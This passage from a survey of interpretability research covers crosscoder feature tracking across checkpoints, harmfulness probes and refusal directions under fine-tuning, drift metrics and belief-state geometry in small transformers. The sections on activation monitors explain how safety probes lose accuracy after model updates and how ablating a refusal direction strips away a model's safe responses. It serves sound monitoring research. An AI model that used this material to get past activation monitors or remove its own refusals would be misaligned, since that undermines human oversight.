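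The annotations support this as a tendency, but there are exceptions. Two features that respond to line breaks also have most of their effect at 286 billion tokens. In OLMo, a feature for nouns formed from verbs has all its effect at the earliest of the three checkpoints, the reverse of the order in Pythia. The result can also depend on which checkpoints the crosscoder is trained on. In a crosscoder trained only on Pythia at 1 and 4 billion tokens, a feature for plural nouns that name groups of people has all its effect at 1 billion.

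A feature can disappear from a crosscoder even though the model still represents the concept. OLMo's crosscoder has one feature for regular plural nouns with all its effect at 4 billion tokens and another with all its effect at 33 billion. OLMo is very unlikely to have lost the concept by 33 billion tokens, which is about when its accuracy levelled off. The crosscoder more probably assigned separate features to successive versions of the same concept. The same could be true of the "man" feature in Pythia, whose effect almost disappears at 4 billion tokens and then returns.

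Bayazit and colleagues compared BLOOM checkpoints at 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens to test whether features for one language merge into features for several. A feature for English main verbs had 78 percent of its effect at the first checkpoint. A feature for relative pronouns in several languages, including "that" and "que", had nearly equal shares of its effect at all three. The ten most influential features for each language overlapped most at the last checkpoint, especially for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The team takes this as a sign of shared grammar.

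Some of the added overlap may have little to do with grammar. Seven features that have most of their effect at the last checkpoint appear in the annotations for both English and French. Two respond to punctuation or brackets, and the annotators could not interpret the other five. Hindi shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of those it did share also responded to punctuation.

### What the ablations confirm

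To check the relative indirect effect, Bayazit and colleagues removed the ten most influential features one at a time and compared the damage at two checkpoints. Removing a feature with a high score should do more damage at the later checkpoint. The rank correlation between the score and the ratio of the damage at the two checkpoints averaged 0.945 in Pythia and 0.952 in OLMo, across four kinds of agreement and three pairs of checkpoints per model. For the relative decoder norm, the averages were 0.787 and 0.843.

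The decoder norm's lowest correlation was 0.316, on one kind of agreement in Pythia between 128 million and 1 billion tokens, compared with 0.934 for the relative indirect effect. In OLMo between 4 and 33 billion tokens, the decoder norm's average correlation was slightly higher than that of the relative indirect effect, at 0.941 compared with 0.915.

These results show that the gradient estimate is accurate. They are weaker evidence that the features are the units the model computes with, because removing a feature measures nearly the same quantity that the gradients estimate. Both procedures also use the crosscoder's division into features without testing it.

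### How well the crosscoder fits

Replacing Pythia's real activations with the three-checkpoint crosscoder's reconstructions raised the loss by 0.03 at 1 billion training tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. An increase of 0.54 lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 42 percent on geometric average, so the reconstruction misses much of what the finished model uses, which may include some features.

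Bayazit and colleagues attribute the small increases in loss at early checkpoints to the high loss these models already have, since a model that predicts poorly has less performance to lose. The small increases therefore don't prove a good fit. They also found features from early checkpoints harder to interpret, and other researchers had already found that sparse autoencoders do badly on random networks.

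*Dead features*, which never activate on the validation text, were a smaller problem. Most crosscoders had fewer than 20. The one for the OLMo checkpoints at 33 billion and 3 trillion tokens had 425, only 2.6 percent of its dictionary.

### Features that only look new

The sparsity penalty can make a feature that is present at both checkpoints look specific to one. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this happens.

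In *complete shrinkage*, the penalty removes a weak version of a feature altogether. Suppose an active feature adds a vector of length $s$ to a checkpoint's activations, and the crosscoder gives it length $r$. The feature then contributes $(s-r)^2+\lambda r$ to the loss, which is smallest at $r=s-\lambda/2$, or at 0 if $s$ is below $\lambda/2$. Bayazit and colleagues used $\lambda=2$, which turns true lengths of 0.9 and 5 at two checkpoints into 0 and 4. The relative decoder norm is then 1, as if the feature had just appeared, although the true lengths give 0.85.

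In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder represents one concept with different features at different checkpoints. The penalty doesn't prevent this, because it can be the same whether one feature represents the concept at both checkpoints or two features each represent it at one.

Minder and colleagues' *latent scaling* test takes a feature that seems to exist in only one model and finds the multiple of its vector that best fits the other model's activations. If this multiple is near zero relative to the one for the feature's own model, the feature is specific to that model. Otherwise, it only appeared specific. This error comes from shrinkage if the feature fits the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild, and from decoupling if it fits the rebuilt part.

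They applied the test to a crosscoder for the language model Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. Most of the 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat model failed. *BatchTopK*, a method that keeps only the strongest activations in each batch instead of penalising vector length, largely avoided the problem.

Bayazit and colleagues used the older penalty, so some of their checkpoint-specific features may be artefacts. The relative indirect effect does not remove this risk, because a feature can influence a checkpoint's output only through its vector for that checkpoint. If the penalty has shrunk that vector to zero, the measured effect is zero too. For the same reason, the ablations cannot reveal the error. Latent scaling could reveal it, but Minder and colleagues tested that method on fine-tuned models, not pretraining checkpoints.

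Switching to BatchTopK may make the features more dependent on the random seed. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders using the related TopK method depended more on the seed than those using the older penalty. Real differences between models can also be hard to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report that features exclusive to one model tend to be active more often and to mix unrelated patterns.

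### Other studies that follow features

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained a single crosscoder on 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, with a separate crosscoder for each model and checkpoints starting at step 0. Some features existed in the randomly initialized network and later decayed. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens, between Bayazit and colleagues' checkpoints at 1 and 4 billion. Most of these new features lasted for more than 60 percent of the checkpoints.

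Their crosscoder fitted each checkpoint about as well as an autoencoder trained on that checkpoint alone, which reduces the worry about early fits. They also used a different sparsity penalty and checked the decoder norms with linear probes. The probes predicted a feature's activity from the model's activations less accurately where its decoder vector was shorter, with an average correlation of −0.867 between vector length and probe error. Shrinkage would weaken this relationship, so shrinkage probably wasn't widespread.

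Ge and colleagues agree that simpler features tend to come first, but the tendency is modest. When a language model rated 100 features for complexity, the ratings correlated at 0.31 with when each feature peaked. On sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns formed before features that mark the end of the phrase between subject and verb. Removing a few dozen of the most important features was enough to disrupt subject-verb agreement.

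Ge and colleagues also observed that a concept can seem to vanish because different features represent it at different stages of training. Three features in Pythia-160M all responded to long passages of repeated text, but each existed only during its own stretch of training. In larger dictionaries, the same concept split into more features, though almost exactly one was active at each checkpoint after step 2,000. They consider this rare and mostly limited to frequently active features. The plural-noun features in OLMo look like a similar case.

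Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) used another method, SAE-Track, in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*. They trained an autoencoder for each checkpoint, starting from the previous checkpoint's autoencoder so that a feature usually kept the same number. The inputs that a feature responds to can change between checkpoints in SAE-Track, but not in a crosscoder. They found that some features kept their meaning, some shifted to a new one and some developed from noise into a coherent group.

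In Pythia-410M, features for single tokens were present from the first checkpoint, while features for broader concepts formed gradually. This agrees with the other two studies. However, the earliest token features are not evidence of learning, because an autoencoder can find such features even in a random network, which gives each token its own embedding.

Both Ge and Xu found that a feature's direction is less stable than its meaning. In Ge and colleagues' crosscoder, feature directions before and after step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular. These features hardly existed before then, so their early directions may mean little. But across the whole set of features, lengths and the angles between features also changed around that time, which a rotation alone could not cause. The number of dimensions the features occupied fell and then rose, much like the early collapse and recovery of effective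 rank.

After step 1,000, the directions kept turning slowly but stayed recognisably similar to their earlier ones. Xu and colleagues also found that feature directions kept drifting after the features' meaning had settled, and became fully stable only late in training. A direction taken from an early checkpoint may therefore fail to detect a concept that the model still represents later.

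## Fine-tuned language models: whether known directions keep their meaning

Suppose an engineer flags dangerous prompts using a direction in a language model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. If the developer then trains the model further, the engineer needs to know whether the direction still works, because feature directions keep turning during pretraining even after their meaning has settled. Recent tests suggest that old directions often remain good detectors, although some fail badly after quite small updates. There is less evidence that they still control the model's behaviour.

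### Finding a direction and testing it later

The simplest way to find a direction is to run harmful and harmless prompts through the model, average the activations of each group and subtract one average from the other. A prompt's score is then the dot product of its activations with this *difference of means*. A linear probe learns its own weights for separating the two groups, and its weight vector is also a direction. To *steer* a model, a researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the residual stream while the model writes its answer:

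$$d=\mu_{\text{harm}}-\mu_{\text{safe}},\qquad \text{score}(x)=d\cdot x,\qquad x\leftarrow x+\alpha d$$

After further training, the researcher can extract the direction again and measure its angle to the old one. The old direction may still work even if the angle is large, so it is also worth applying the old probe, unchanged, to the new model's activations. Most studies report the result as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. A probe can have a high AUC even if the model doesn't use the direction, so some researchers also steer the new model with the old direction and check whether its behaviour changes as expected.

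### Harmfulness directions in OLMo 3

In an exploratory report from 2026, Maruyama and Pace followed harmfulness directions through 39 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. The checkpoints run from random weights to the base model, then through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and DPO to the final Instruct model. The harmful prompts were of seven kinds: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. Each direction runs from the mean activation on harmless instructions to the mean activation on about 1,000 harmful prompts. All the directions come from layer 15, which separated harmful from harmless prompts best in the Instruct model.

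The seven directions never merged into one. The directions for drugs, financial crime, non-violent crime and violence stayed close together, the privacy direction stayed apart, and those for hate speech and discrimination lay in between. Some similarity is inevitable because all seven directions are measured from nearly the same harmless mean. If the harmless mean and the harmful means were unrelated points at equal distances from the origin, any two directions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.5. The grouping also appeared in the random network, so at least some of it comes from the wording of the prompts.

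These relations changed most early in training. Each subcategory's similarity to a general harmfulness direction shifted sharply within about the first 1,000 steps, then barely changed. Maruyama and Pace compared the similarities between subcategories at six checkpoints and found the largest change between step 0 and step 100,000. The lengths of the directions also settled early. The main later change came with SFT, when the privacy and hate speech directions moved somewhat closer to the general harmfulness direction.

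The directions kept turning, and a direction resembled its earlier versions much more within each of three periods (early and middle pretraining, late pretraining, and post-training) than across them. The largest single shift occurred between the base model and the SFT model, and most of it persisted through DPO and the Instruct model.

All seven directions turned almost together, and the mean activation on harmless prompts moved at the same times. This suggests that the whole space was changing, not just the representation of harm. A rotation of the whole space would turn every direction but leave the angles between them unchanged, which is roughly what happened after the early reorganisation. Maruyama and Pace leave open whether a single simple map explains most of the change. One could test this by fitting a rotation between checkpoints on unrelated text and then applying it to the harmfulness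 directions.

### Why a high score can mislead

The directions had an AUC of about 0.9 or higher on held-out prompts from the same datasets, even in the random network, which had learned nothing about harm. Random weights still give each word its own vector, so a direction can separate the two groups by vocabulary alone.

Maruyama and Pace had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different vocabulary with the same meaning. In some subcategories, AUC at early checkpoints fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy it stayed near its maximum, even with random weights, so some other cue must have survived the rewriting. They then used test sets in which each harmless prompt is a harmful one with the dangerous content replaced and the sentence structure kept. On these, the random network's AUC was about 0.5 to 0.7, according to an earlier draft by Maruyama and Pace, and scores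 rose more steadily with training. When the harmless prompts were also paraphrased, scores at early checkpoints were high again, so sentence structure alone can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

The same problem affects tests of old directions on new checkpoints. A direction taken from step 1,000 or 10,000 worked throughout pretraining but got worse in post-training, while directions from about step 80,000 onwards worked on later checkpoints from both stages. The direction from the random network also scored well on late checkpoints, although it cannot contain a learned concept. All these tests used the original prompts, so the improvement around step 80,000 may partly show when the model's handling of certain words became stable, and not only when a stable harmfulness direction formed.

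### Which directions steer the finished model

Maruyama and Pace tested directions from six checkpoints by steering, which does not depend on separating two sets of test prompts. They added the directions to the Instruct model, which refused about 31 percent of a mixed set of harmful and harmless questions without steering. Directions from the earliest checkpoints made its answers incoherent, and scaling them to a suitable length did not give reliable control over refusals. From about step 100,000, directions changed the refusal rate predictably at small strengths, and directions from post-training had a much stronger effect.

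Pushing towards harmfulness could make the model refuse nearly everything, while pushing away from it reduced refusals only modestly. Maruyama and Pace take this as a sign that perceived harm is only one cause of refusal.

Post-training directions may steer better because they capture preparation for a refusal as well as harm. An Instruct model tends to refuse the harmful prompts and answer the harmless ones, so the difference between its mean activations could reflect both. A direction from the base model would contain much less preparation for a refusal. It could represent harm equally well and still have a weaker effect on refusals, the only behaviour the experiment measured apart from incoherence.

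### Reusing a probe on a successor model

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. The successors were the developer's instruction-tuned model and a *distilled* model, which had trained on reasoning examples written by a stronger model. The prompts came from XSTest, which pairs dangerous requests with harmless ones that contain the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?"

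The difference-of-means direction turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the old probe's AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. These angles are small for a space with thousands of dimensions, where random directions are nearly perpendicular. If each group of prompts forms a round Gaussian cloud, an old probe at angle $\theta$ to the new direction keeps a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation between the groups. At 30 degrees it keeps 87 percent, which would lower an AUC of 0.90 only to about 0.87. The probes on the distilled models had higher AUCs than this formula predicts, probably because part of the rotation was into directions that do not affect the probe's output.

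Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Most of them turned by similar amounts under distillation. Like the results for OLMo, this suggests that the whole space changed.

A probe's false alarm rate can change while its AUC stays stable, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the threshold for raising an alarm. On a second set of harmless but alarming prompts, the probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42 percent in the base models and 38 to 68 percent in the distilled models. An engineer who keeps the probe should therefore set the threshold again.

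Duan's results are less reassuring. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes trained on two instruction-tuned models and then updated the models in twelve ways. Rounding the weights to save memory hardly mattered: only about 2 percent of probes lost 0.05 AUC or more. After fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone, 43 percent did. The damage depended heavily on what the probe was for. These figures cover all twelve updates:

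| What the probe detects | AUC before the update | Median change | Share losing at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.85 | −0.089 | 57% |
| Harmful requests | 0.95 | −0.024 | 36% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | −0.014 | 21% |
| Unsafe requests in XSTest | 0.99 | −0.005 | 8% |

The last row uses the same prompts as Tsatsos, and on those prompts the two studies agree. Tsatsos may therefore have chosen a test on which probes hold up unusually well. However, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that AUC on XSTest fell by 0.08 to 0.10 after refusal training of a 3-billion-parameter model, so these probes can also degrade.

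The token positions a probe reads may also matter. Tsatsos averaged activations over the last eight tokens of the prompt itself, while Duan used the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, just before the model answers. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied how models judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and swapped activations between checkpoints from different stages of post-training. From the middle layers onwards, swapping activations at positions after the text transferred the change in judgement, but swapping those within the text did not. A probe that reads those later positions may therefore be more affected by fine-tuning.

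The lost accuracy is usually recoverable. When Duan retrained probes on the updated models, they regained a median of 98 percent of it. Another repair needed no labels. Duan ran the same prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applied the original probe to the mapped activations. This recovered at least half the lost AUC, Duan's threshold for a repair, in all 111 cases that needed it. For personal information, the best AUC returned almost exactly to its original level. Maps fitted on mismatched pairs of activations failed. The information was therefore still present in the updated models, but in different coordinates.

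For truthfulness, *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that probes trained on the base version of Mistral 7B worked about as well on the instruct version as the instruct version's own probes. Across three datasets, the base model's probes were between 0.1 percentage points less accurate and 4.7 points more accurate. But successful transfer is little evidence that the model uses the information the probe detects. In Laubrock's experiments with negated statements, probes could tell true from false almost perfectly in every model, yet several base models answered badly, and post-training improved the answers.

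### Old features in new roles

A feature can keep its direction after fine-tuning but respond to different inputs. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on six base models and applied them to the corresponding chat models. The autoencoders reconstructed the chat models' activations only 7 to 9 percent worse. But on a token whose activations differed substantially between the base and chat models, only 10 to 50 percent of the features active in either model were active in both.

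They then tried to rebuild the direction that controls refusal in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. From one base-model autoencoder, they picked the 64 features that responded most selectively to harmful prompts, once using the base model's activations and once using the chat model's. Only five features were in both sets. Removing the direction built from the chat model's set cut the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100 percent to about 10 percent, while removing the one built from the base model's set cut it only to about 70 percent. Adding the chat-model direction to harmless prompts produced refusals about half the time, compared with less than 5 percent for the base-model direction.

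Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reuses existing features in new situations, so a feature's label may need checking even if its vector still fits the new model. Steering with base-model directions sometimes works. Galichin and colleagues describe earlier research that found a direction in a base model that makes a reasoning model backtrack, or reconsider a step it has just written.

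### The shape of the cloud during fine-tuning

These studies follow directions chosen in advance. *Persistent homology* instead describes the shape of a whole cloud of activation vectors. It joins any two points within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other and fills in every resulting triangle. As $\varepsilon$ grows, separate clusters merge, and loops appear and later fill in. A *barcode* lists the distances at which each cluster or loop appears and disappears.

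In the square of four points used earlier, neighbouring corners are 1.41 apart and opposite corners are 2 apart, so the points join into a loop at distance 1.41 and the loop fills in at 2. If the first axis is stretched by a factor of 3, no loop forms, because the triangles fill in as soon as their sides join. Like effective rank, the barcode ignores rotation and which input each point represents, so harmful and harmless prompts could swap places without changing it.

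In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on helpful responses, harmless responses or a mixture. They computed barcodes from the last-token activations of 250 prompts at a time and measured how much the barcodes changed between successive checkpoints. The loops changed fastest very early, at steps 5 to 20 in the three models with published peak times, then slowed. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and training data, change was significantly more concentrated in the first third of training than it was with the checkpoints shuffled.

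In the three base models, the geometry changed while the refusal rate for harmful prompts stayed at about 2 to 3 percent. The models' next-token probabilities, a finer measure of behaviour, did change, but they changed fastest at the same checkpoint as the barcodes or one checkpoint later, so the barcodes gave little advance warning. Simpler measures, such as the movement of the cloud's centre, also showed the early burst, although the barcodes kept changing for longer.

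During the burst, the three kinds of training data were statistically indistinguishable. Fine-tuning on ordinary text might produce the same burst, so it may have nothing to do with alignment. The barcodes also contain a lot of noise, as a random Gaussian cloud of the same size and dimension produced about 238 loops.

### A stability score from pairwise distances

Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Canary*, proposes a score called Shesha that, unlike a barcode, keeps track of which input is which. It starts from a table of cosine distances between all pairs of inputs. To test one model's internal consistency, Raju splits the neurons into two random halves, computes a table from each and takes the rank correlation $\rho_s$ between the tables, averaged over 30 splits. To measure *drift* between a base model and its successor, he compares their full tables:

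$$\text{drift}=1-\rho_s(D_{\text{base}},D_{\text{successor}})$$

Across 23 pairs of models, drift measured by Shesha averaged 25.1 percent, compared with 12.9 percent for one minus CKA. In the Llama family, the figures were 34.0 and 6.5 percent. The two percentages have different units, so Shesha's larger numbers don't necessarily mean it is more sensitive, although Raju concludes that it detects nearly twice as much change.

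The same objection applies to Raju's test of early warning. He added increasing noise to 26 sentence-embedding models, and Shesha passed a 5 percent threshold before CKA in 19 of them and tied with it in the rest. But Shesha, CKA and Procrustes distance tracked the loss of accuracy about equally well, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.94. Without a fixed threshold, their AUCs for detecting harmful low-rank changes to the weights were also close, at 0.990, 0.987 and 0.988.

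Procrustes distance raised many more false alarms than Shesha or CKA. When such changes lowered accuracy by less than 1 percent, Procrustes signalled drift in 44 percent of cases, compared with 7.3 percent for each of the other two. (A figure in the paper gives 38.7 percent for Procrustes and 6.5 percent for Shesha.) Much of this gap depends on the threshold. With thresholds set to give each score a 5 percent false alarm rate, Shesha detected 90.2 percent of the harmful changes and Procrustes detected 85.4 percent.

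The split-half version of Shesha is sensitive to rotation because it depends on which neurons carry which information. Raju explains Shesha's advantage over CKA by this sensitivity, but the drift formula lacks it, because rotation leaves every cosine distance unchanged. An engineer therefore can't use the drift score to determine whether a harmfulness direction has rotated.

Some of the measured drift may come from differences in the inputs. Raju applied a chat template, the markers that frame a user's message, to any model that had one, so the two models in a pair did not always receive the same text. The drift between two Pythia models trained separately, one of them on data without duplicates, was 10.6 percent, lower than in 21 of the other 22 pairs. It would be surprising if instruction tuning really changed the geometry more than a separate training run.

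Overall consistency also poorly predicted whether a particular direction can steer a model. In 35 sentence-embedding models, Raju measured how far steering along a sentiment direction could lower a classifier's accuracy. The split-half score correlated with this effect at only 0.10. A version that compares the distance table with the sentiment labels correlated at 0.96, and a standard measure of how well the two classes separate correlated at 0.89.

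## Small transformers whose correct geometry is known in advance

Most of the comparisons so far measure a network against an earlier or later version of itself. They can show that a representation has stopped changing, but not that it has reached the correct geometry for its task. For some artificial data, researchers can derive that geometry from theory before training begins. They can then measure how far each checkpoint is from it, rather than from the last checkpoint, where training may be incomplete.

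### Beliefs about a hidden state

A *hidden Markov process* has a few states that an observer cannot see. At each step, it emits a symbol with probabilities that depend on its state, then randomly stays in that state or moves to another. The best prediction depends on the observer's *belief state*, the probability of each hidden state given all the symbols so far.

Suppose a process has two states, A and B. It emits heads with probability 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B, and after each symbol it stays in the same state with probability 0.9. An observer starts with a belief of 0.5 in each state and sees a head. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the process was in A rises to 0.8. The process may then switch states, so the probability of A at the next step is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A second head raises it to about 0.84. Further heads never push it above about 0.87, because a switch is always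 possible. The order of the symbols also matters, because the latest symbol is the best evidence about the current state. A head followed by a tail gives 0.43, while a tail followed by a head gives 0.57.

The same update works for any number of states. For each symbol $x$, let the matrix $T^{(x)}$ hold the probabilities of emitting $x$ and moving from one given state to another. If $\eta$ is the current belief, written as a row, and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, the next belief is

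$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1},\qquad T^{(\text{heads})}=\begin{pmatrix}0.72&0.08\\0.02&0.18\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying (0.5, 0.5) by this matrix gives (0.37, 0.13), and dividing by the sum gives (0.74, 0.26).

A belief over two states is a point on a line segment, and a belief over three is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Such shapes are called *simplexes*. Histories that lead to the same point imply the same predictions for the whole future, so a network that predicts well might arrange its activation vectors in the same pattern as the belief points.

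### The fractal in the residual stream

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested this idea on the Mess3 process, which has three hidden states and three symbols. The state persists with probability 0.9, and each state emits its characteristic symbol with probability 0.85. Each symbol maps the triangle of possible beliefs to a smaller region nearer one corner. Applying these three maps repeatedly produces a fractal, a pattern made of ever smaller, distorted copies of itself.

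They trained a four-layer transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream to predict the next symbol. They then ran every possible input sequence through it and calculated the exact belief $b_i$ for each one. Linear regression found the matrix $W$ and vector $c$ that best turn the activations $a_i$ into beliefs:

$$\min_{W,c}\sum_i\lVert b_i-(Wa_i+c)\rVert^2$$

In the final residual stream, the regression found a plane in which the activations closely reproduced the fractal, although the training data did not include the hidden states or the beliefs. The fractal emerged gradually during training, as the regression error and the prediction loss fell. A regression fitted to 20 percent of the data did about as well on the other 80 percent. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal did not come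 merely from searching 64 dimensions for a chosen shape.

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, found the same geometries in transformers and three kinds of recurrent network, including LSTMs. On a process whose beliefs lie in a disc, the error for a transformer and an LSTM fell by more than 80 percent in the first 20 to 40 epochs. Networks with random weights gave a poor fit.

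They fitted a new regression at every epoch, so a falling error shows that the pattern is becoming easier to recover linearly, but not that it stays in the same directions. Testing whether the directions stay the same would require reusing an earlier regression without refitting it, as researchers did with harmfulness probes.

Success in recurrent networks may depend on having a single process to learn. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) used a new hidden Markov process for every sequence and encoded its probabilities in the opening tokens. LSTMs failed to learn to update beliefs correctly, but transformers succeeded, as did Mamba, a newer design that carries a state from step to step as LSTMs do. These networks had to read a new update rule from each sequence, whereas each network in the experiments by Riechers and colleagues could store one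 rule in its weights.

### Why the geometry changes within a layer

A recurrent network can update its belief one symbol at a time, whereas attention processes the earlier symbols together and adds up their contributions. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) derives the geometry this constraint should produce. The formula starts from the belief an observer would have without seeing any symbols, then adds a separate correction for each symbol, which shrinks the further back the symbol is.

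In the two-state example, a head raises the probability of A at that moment by 0.3, and the correction shrinks by a factor of 0.8 with each step. For a run of heads, the exact belief and the sum are:

| Heads in a row | Exact probability of A at the next step | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 1.09 |

The sum overshoots because it gives each new head full weight even when the observer is already fairly sure of A. After three heads, the sum is no longer a valid probability, so a later part of the network has to correct it.

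Piotrowski and colleagues found this division of labour in small transformers trained on versions of Mess3. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that differed from the correct belief geometry. This fractal matched the formula closely when states emitted their own symbol with probability 0.2 to 0.6, and less closely outside that range. The feed-forward network then warped it into the correct geometry.

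The theory also predicted when one attention head would not be enough. In Mess3 the fading factor is $1-3x$, where $x$ is the probability of moving to any particular other state. If $x$ is above one third, the factor is negative and the corrections alternate in sign, which one head cannot reproduce because attention weights cannot be negative. In this case, a transformer with one head learned an incomplete geometry, while one with two heads writing in opposite directions reached the predicted solution.

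A large difference between two places in a network can therefore be a necessary step in the computation, and not a sign of instability.

### Geometry spread over several layers

Shai and colleagues also studied a process that repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Suppose an observer knows where each group of three begins and has just seen the first bit of a group. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 regardless of the first, but the observer will need the first bit to predict the third. The observer's belief must therefore distinguish histories that lead to the same prediction for the next symbol.

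The last layer can discard such distinctions, since it only has to produce the next prediction. Shai and colleagues found that no single layer, including the last, represented the belief geometry well. The geometry appeared only when they joined the activations from all layers into one vector. Distances between the recovered beliefs then matched the true distances with an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Distances between next-symbol predictions gave an $R^2$ of only 0.31.

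A test of one layer can thus miss information that the network has. If training shifts part of the geometry to another layer, that part could also appear to be lost. Joining layers gives the regression a longer vector and so more freedom to fit, which means the joined vector needs its own shuffled and untrained controls. Even a poor fit everywhere would not prove that a network cannot predict well. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves this task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

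In another task with a known target geometry, the full geometry appears at a single stage partway through the network. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) trained small transformers on random walks that must reach an endpoint in a fixed number of steps. A linear probe could read the walker's position and the elapsed time just after attention, and later layers turned these into probabilities for the next step. CKA between versions of the task with different endpoints and obstacles reached 0.95 to 0.97 just after attention, then dropped sharply after the feed-forward network. Recurrent networks predicted equally well without such a separate stage.

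### How many dimensions the beliefs need

Theory can also predict the number of dimensions. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined the outputs of five independent hidden processes into single symbols. A network that keeps a separate belief about each process needs 10 dimensions, whereas a single joint belief about all five would need 242.

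At the start of training, about 100 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the activations. This number soon dropped below 10, then rose to 11 and levelled off. The researchers next replaced some symbols with random ones. This noise makes the five beliefs depend on one another, so representing them separately loses information. The networks still dropped to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps, but with enough noise, they later used more dimensions and recovered some of the lost information.

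This resembles the early fall and later rise of effective rank in Pythia. In the small transformers, the expansion is known to capture dependencies that the simpler arrangement leaves out. Something similar may happen in language models, but nobody can calculate the correct number of dimensions for ordinary text.

### Whether the network uses the beliefs

As with any probe, a good linear fit shows that the beliefs can be read from the activations, not that the network uses them. Shai, Marzen and colleagues acknowledged that they had not directly tested whether it does.

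Linear probes also cannot show whether a network trained on Mess3 represents beliefs or next-symbol probabilities, as Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. Each can be calculated from the other, as in the two-state example, where the probability of heads is 0.2 plus 0.6 times the probability of A.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, ran the missing causal test on the original Mess3 network. They compared ordinary regression with *ridge regression*, which penalises large weights. For a direction with variance $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\kappa$ with the belief, measured on $n$ inputs, the probe's weight is

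$$w=\frac{\kappa}{\sigma^2+\lambda/n},$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, and $\lambda=0$ gives ordinary regression. A direction with variance 1 and covariance 0.5 then gets a weight of 0.5, but one with variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001 gets a weight of 10. With $\lambda/n=0.01$, the second weight shrinks to 0.1 and the first hardly changes.

The researchers steered the network by making the smallest change to its activations that would move the probe's reading to a chosen belief. If the probe relies on directions with almost no variance, a tiny change is enough to move the reading, and the network's predictions barely change. This happened with ordinary regression, where the mean squared error between the steered predictions and the correct ones was 0.214. With ridge regression, the error was 0.002.

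The network therefore uses something close to the beliefs. But the ridge probe recovered them with 42 times the squared error of ordinary regression, and its picture of the fractal was visibly distorted. Much of the ordinary fit's precision came from directions that have almost no effect on the output. Testing on held-out sequences did not reveal this, because ordinary regression fitted those better too. Regression error may also fall during training partly because the fit improves in such directions. Repeating the steering test at each checkpoint would show when the beliefs begin to affect predictions.

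*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers on two processes that influence each other. Linear probes recovered separate beliefs about each process, with $R^2$ reaching at least 0.992 by step 50,000. Replacing one of these beliefs with the belief from another sequence moved the predictions about 98 percent of the way to the correct ones for the new combination. This method did not steer predictions effectively for some other processes.

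Training does not always improve the fit. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) used processes with four hidden states and found that probes recovered beliefs about as well from untrained transformers as from trained ones. Probes did as well or better with just a list of the last four symbols. The hidden states in these processes rarely last more than a few steps, so recent symbols probably contain most of the relevant evidence. This would explain why the result conflicts with that of Riechers and colleagues, who found poor fits in random networks.

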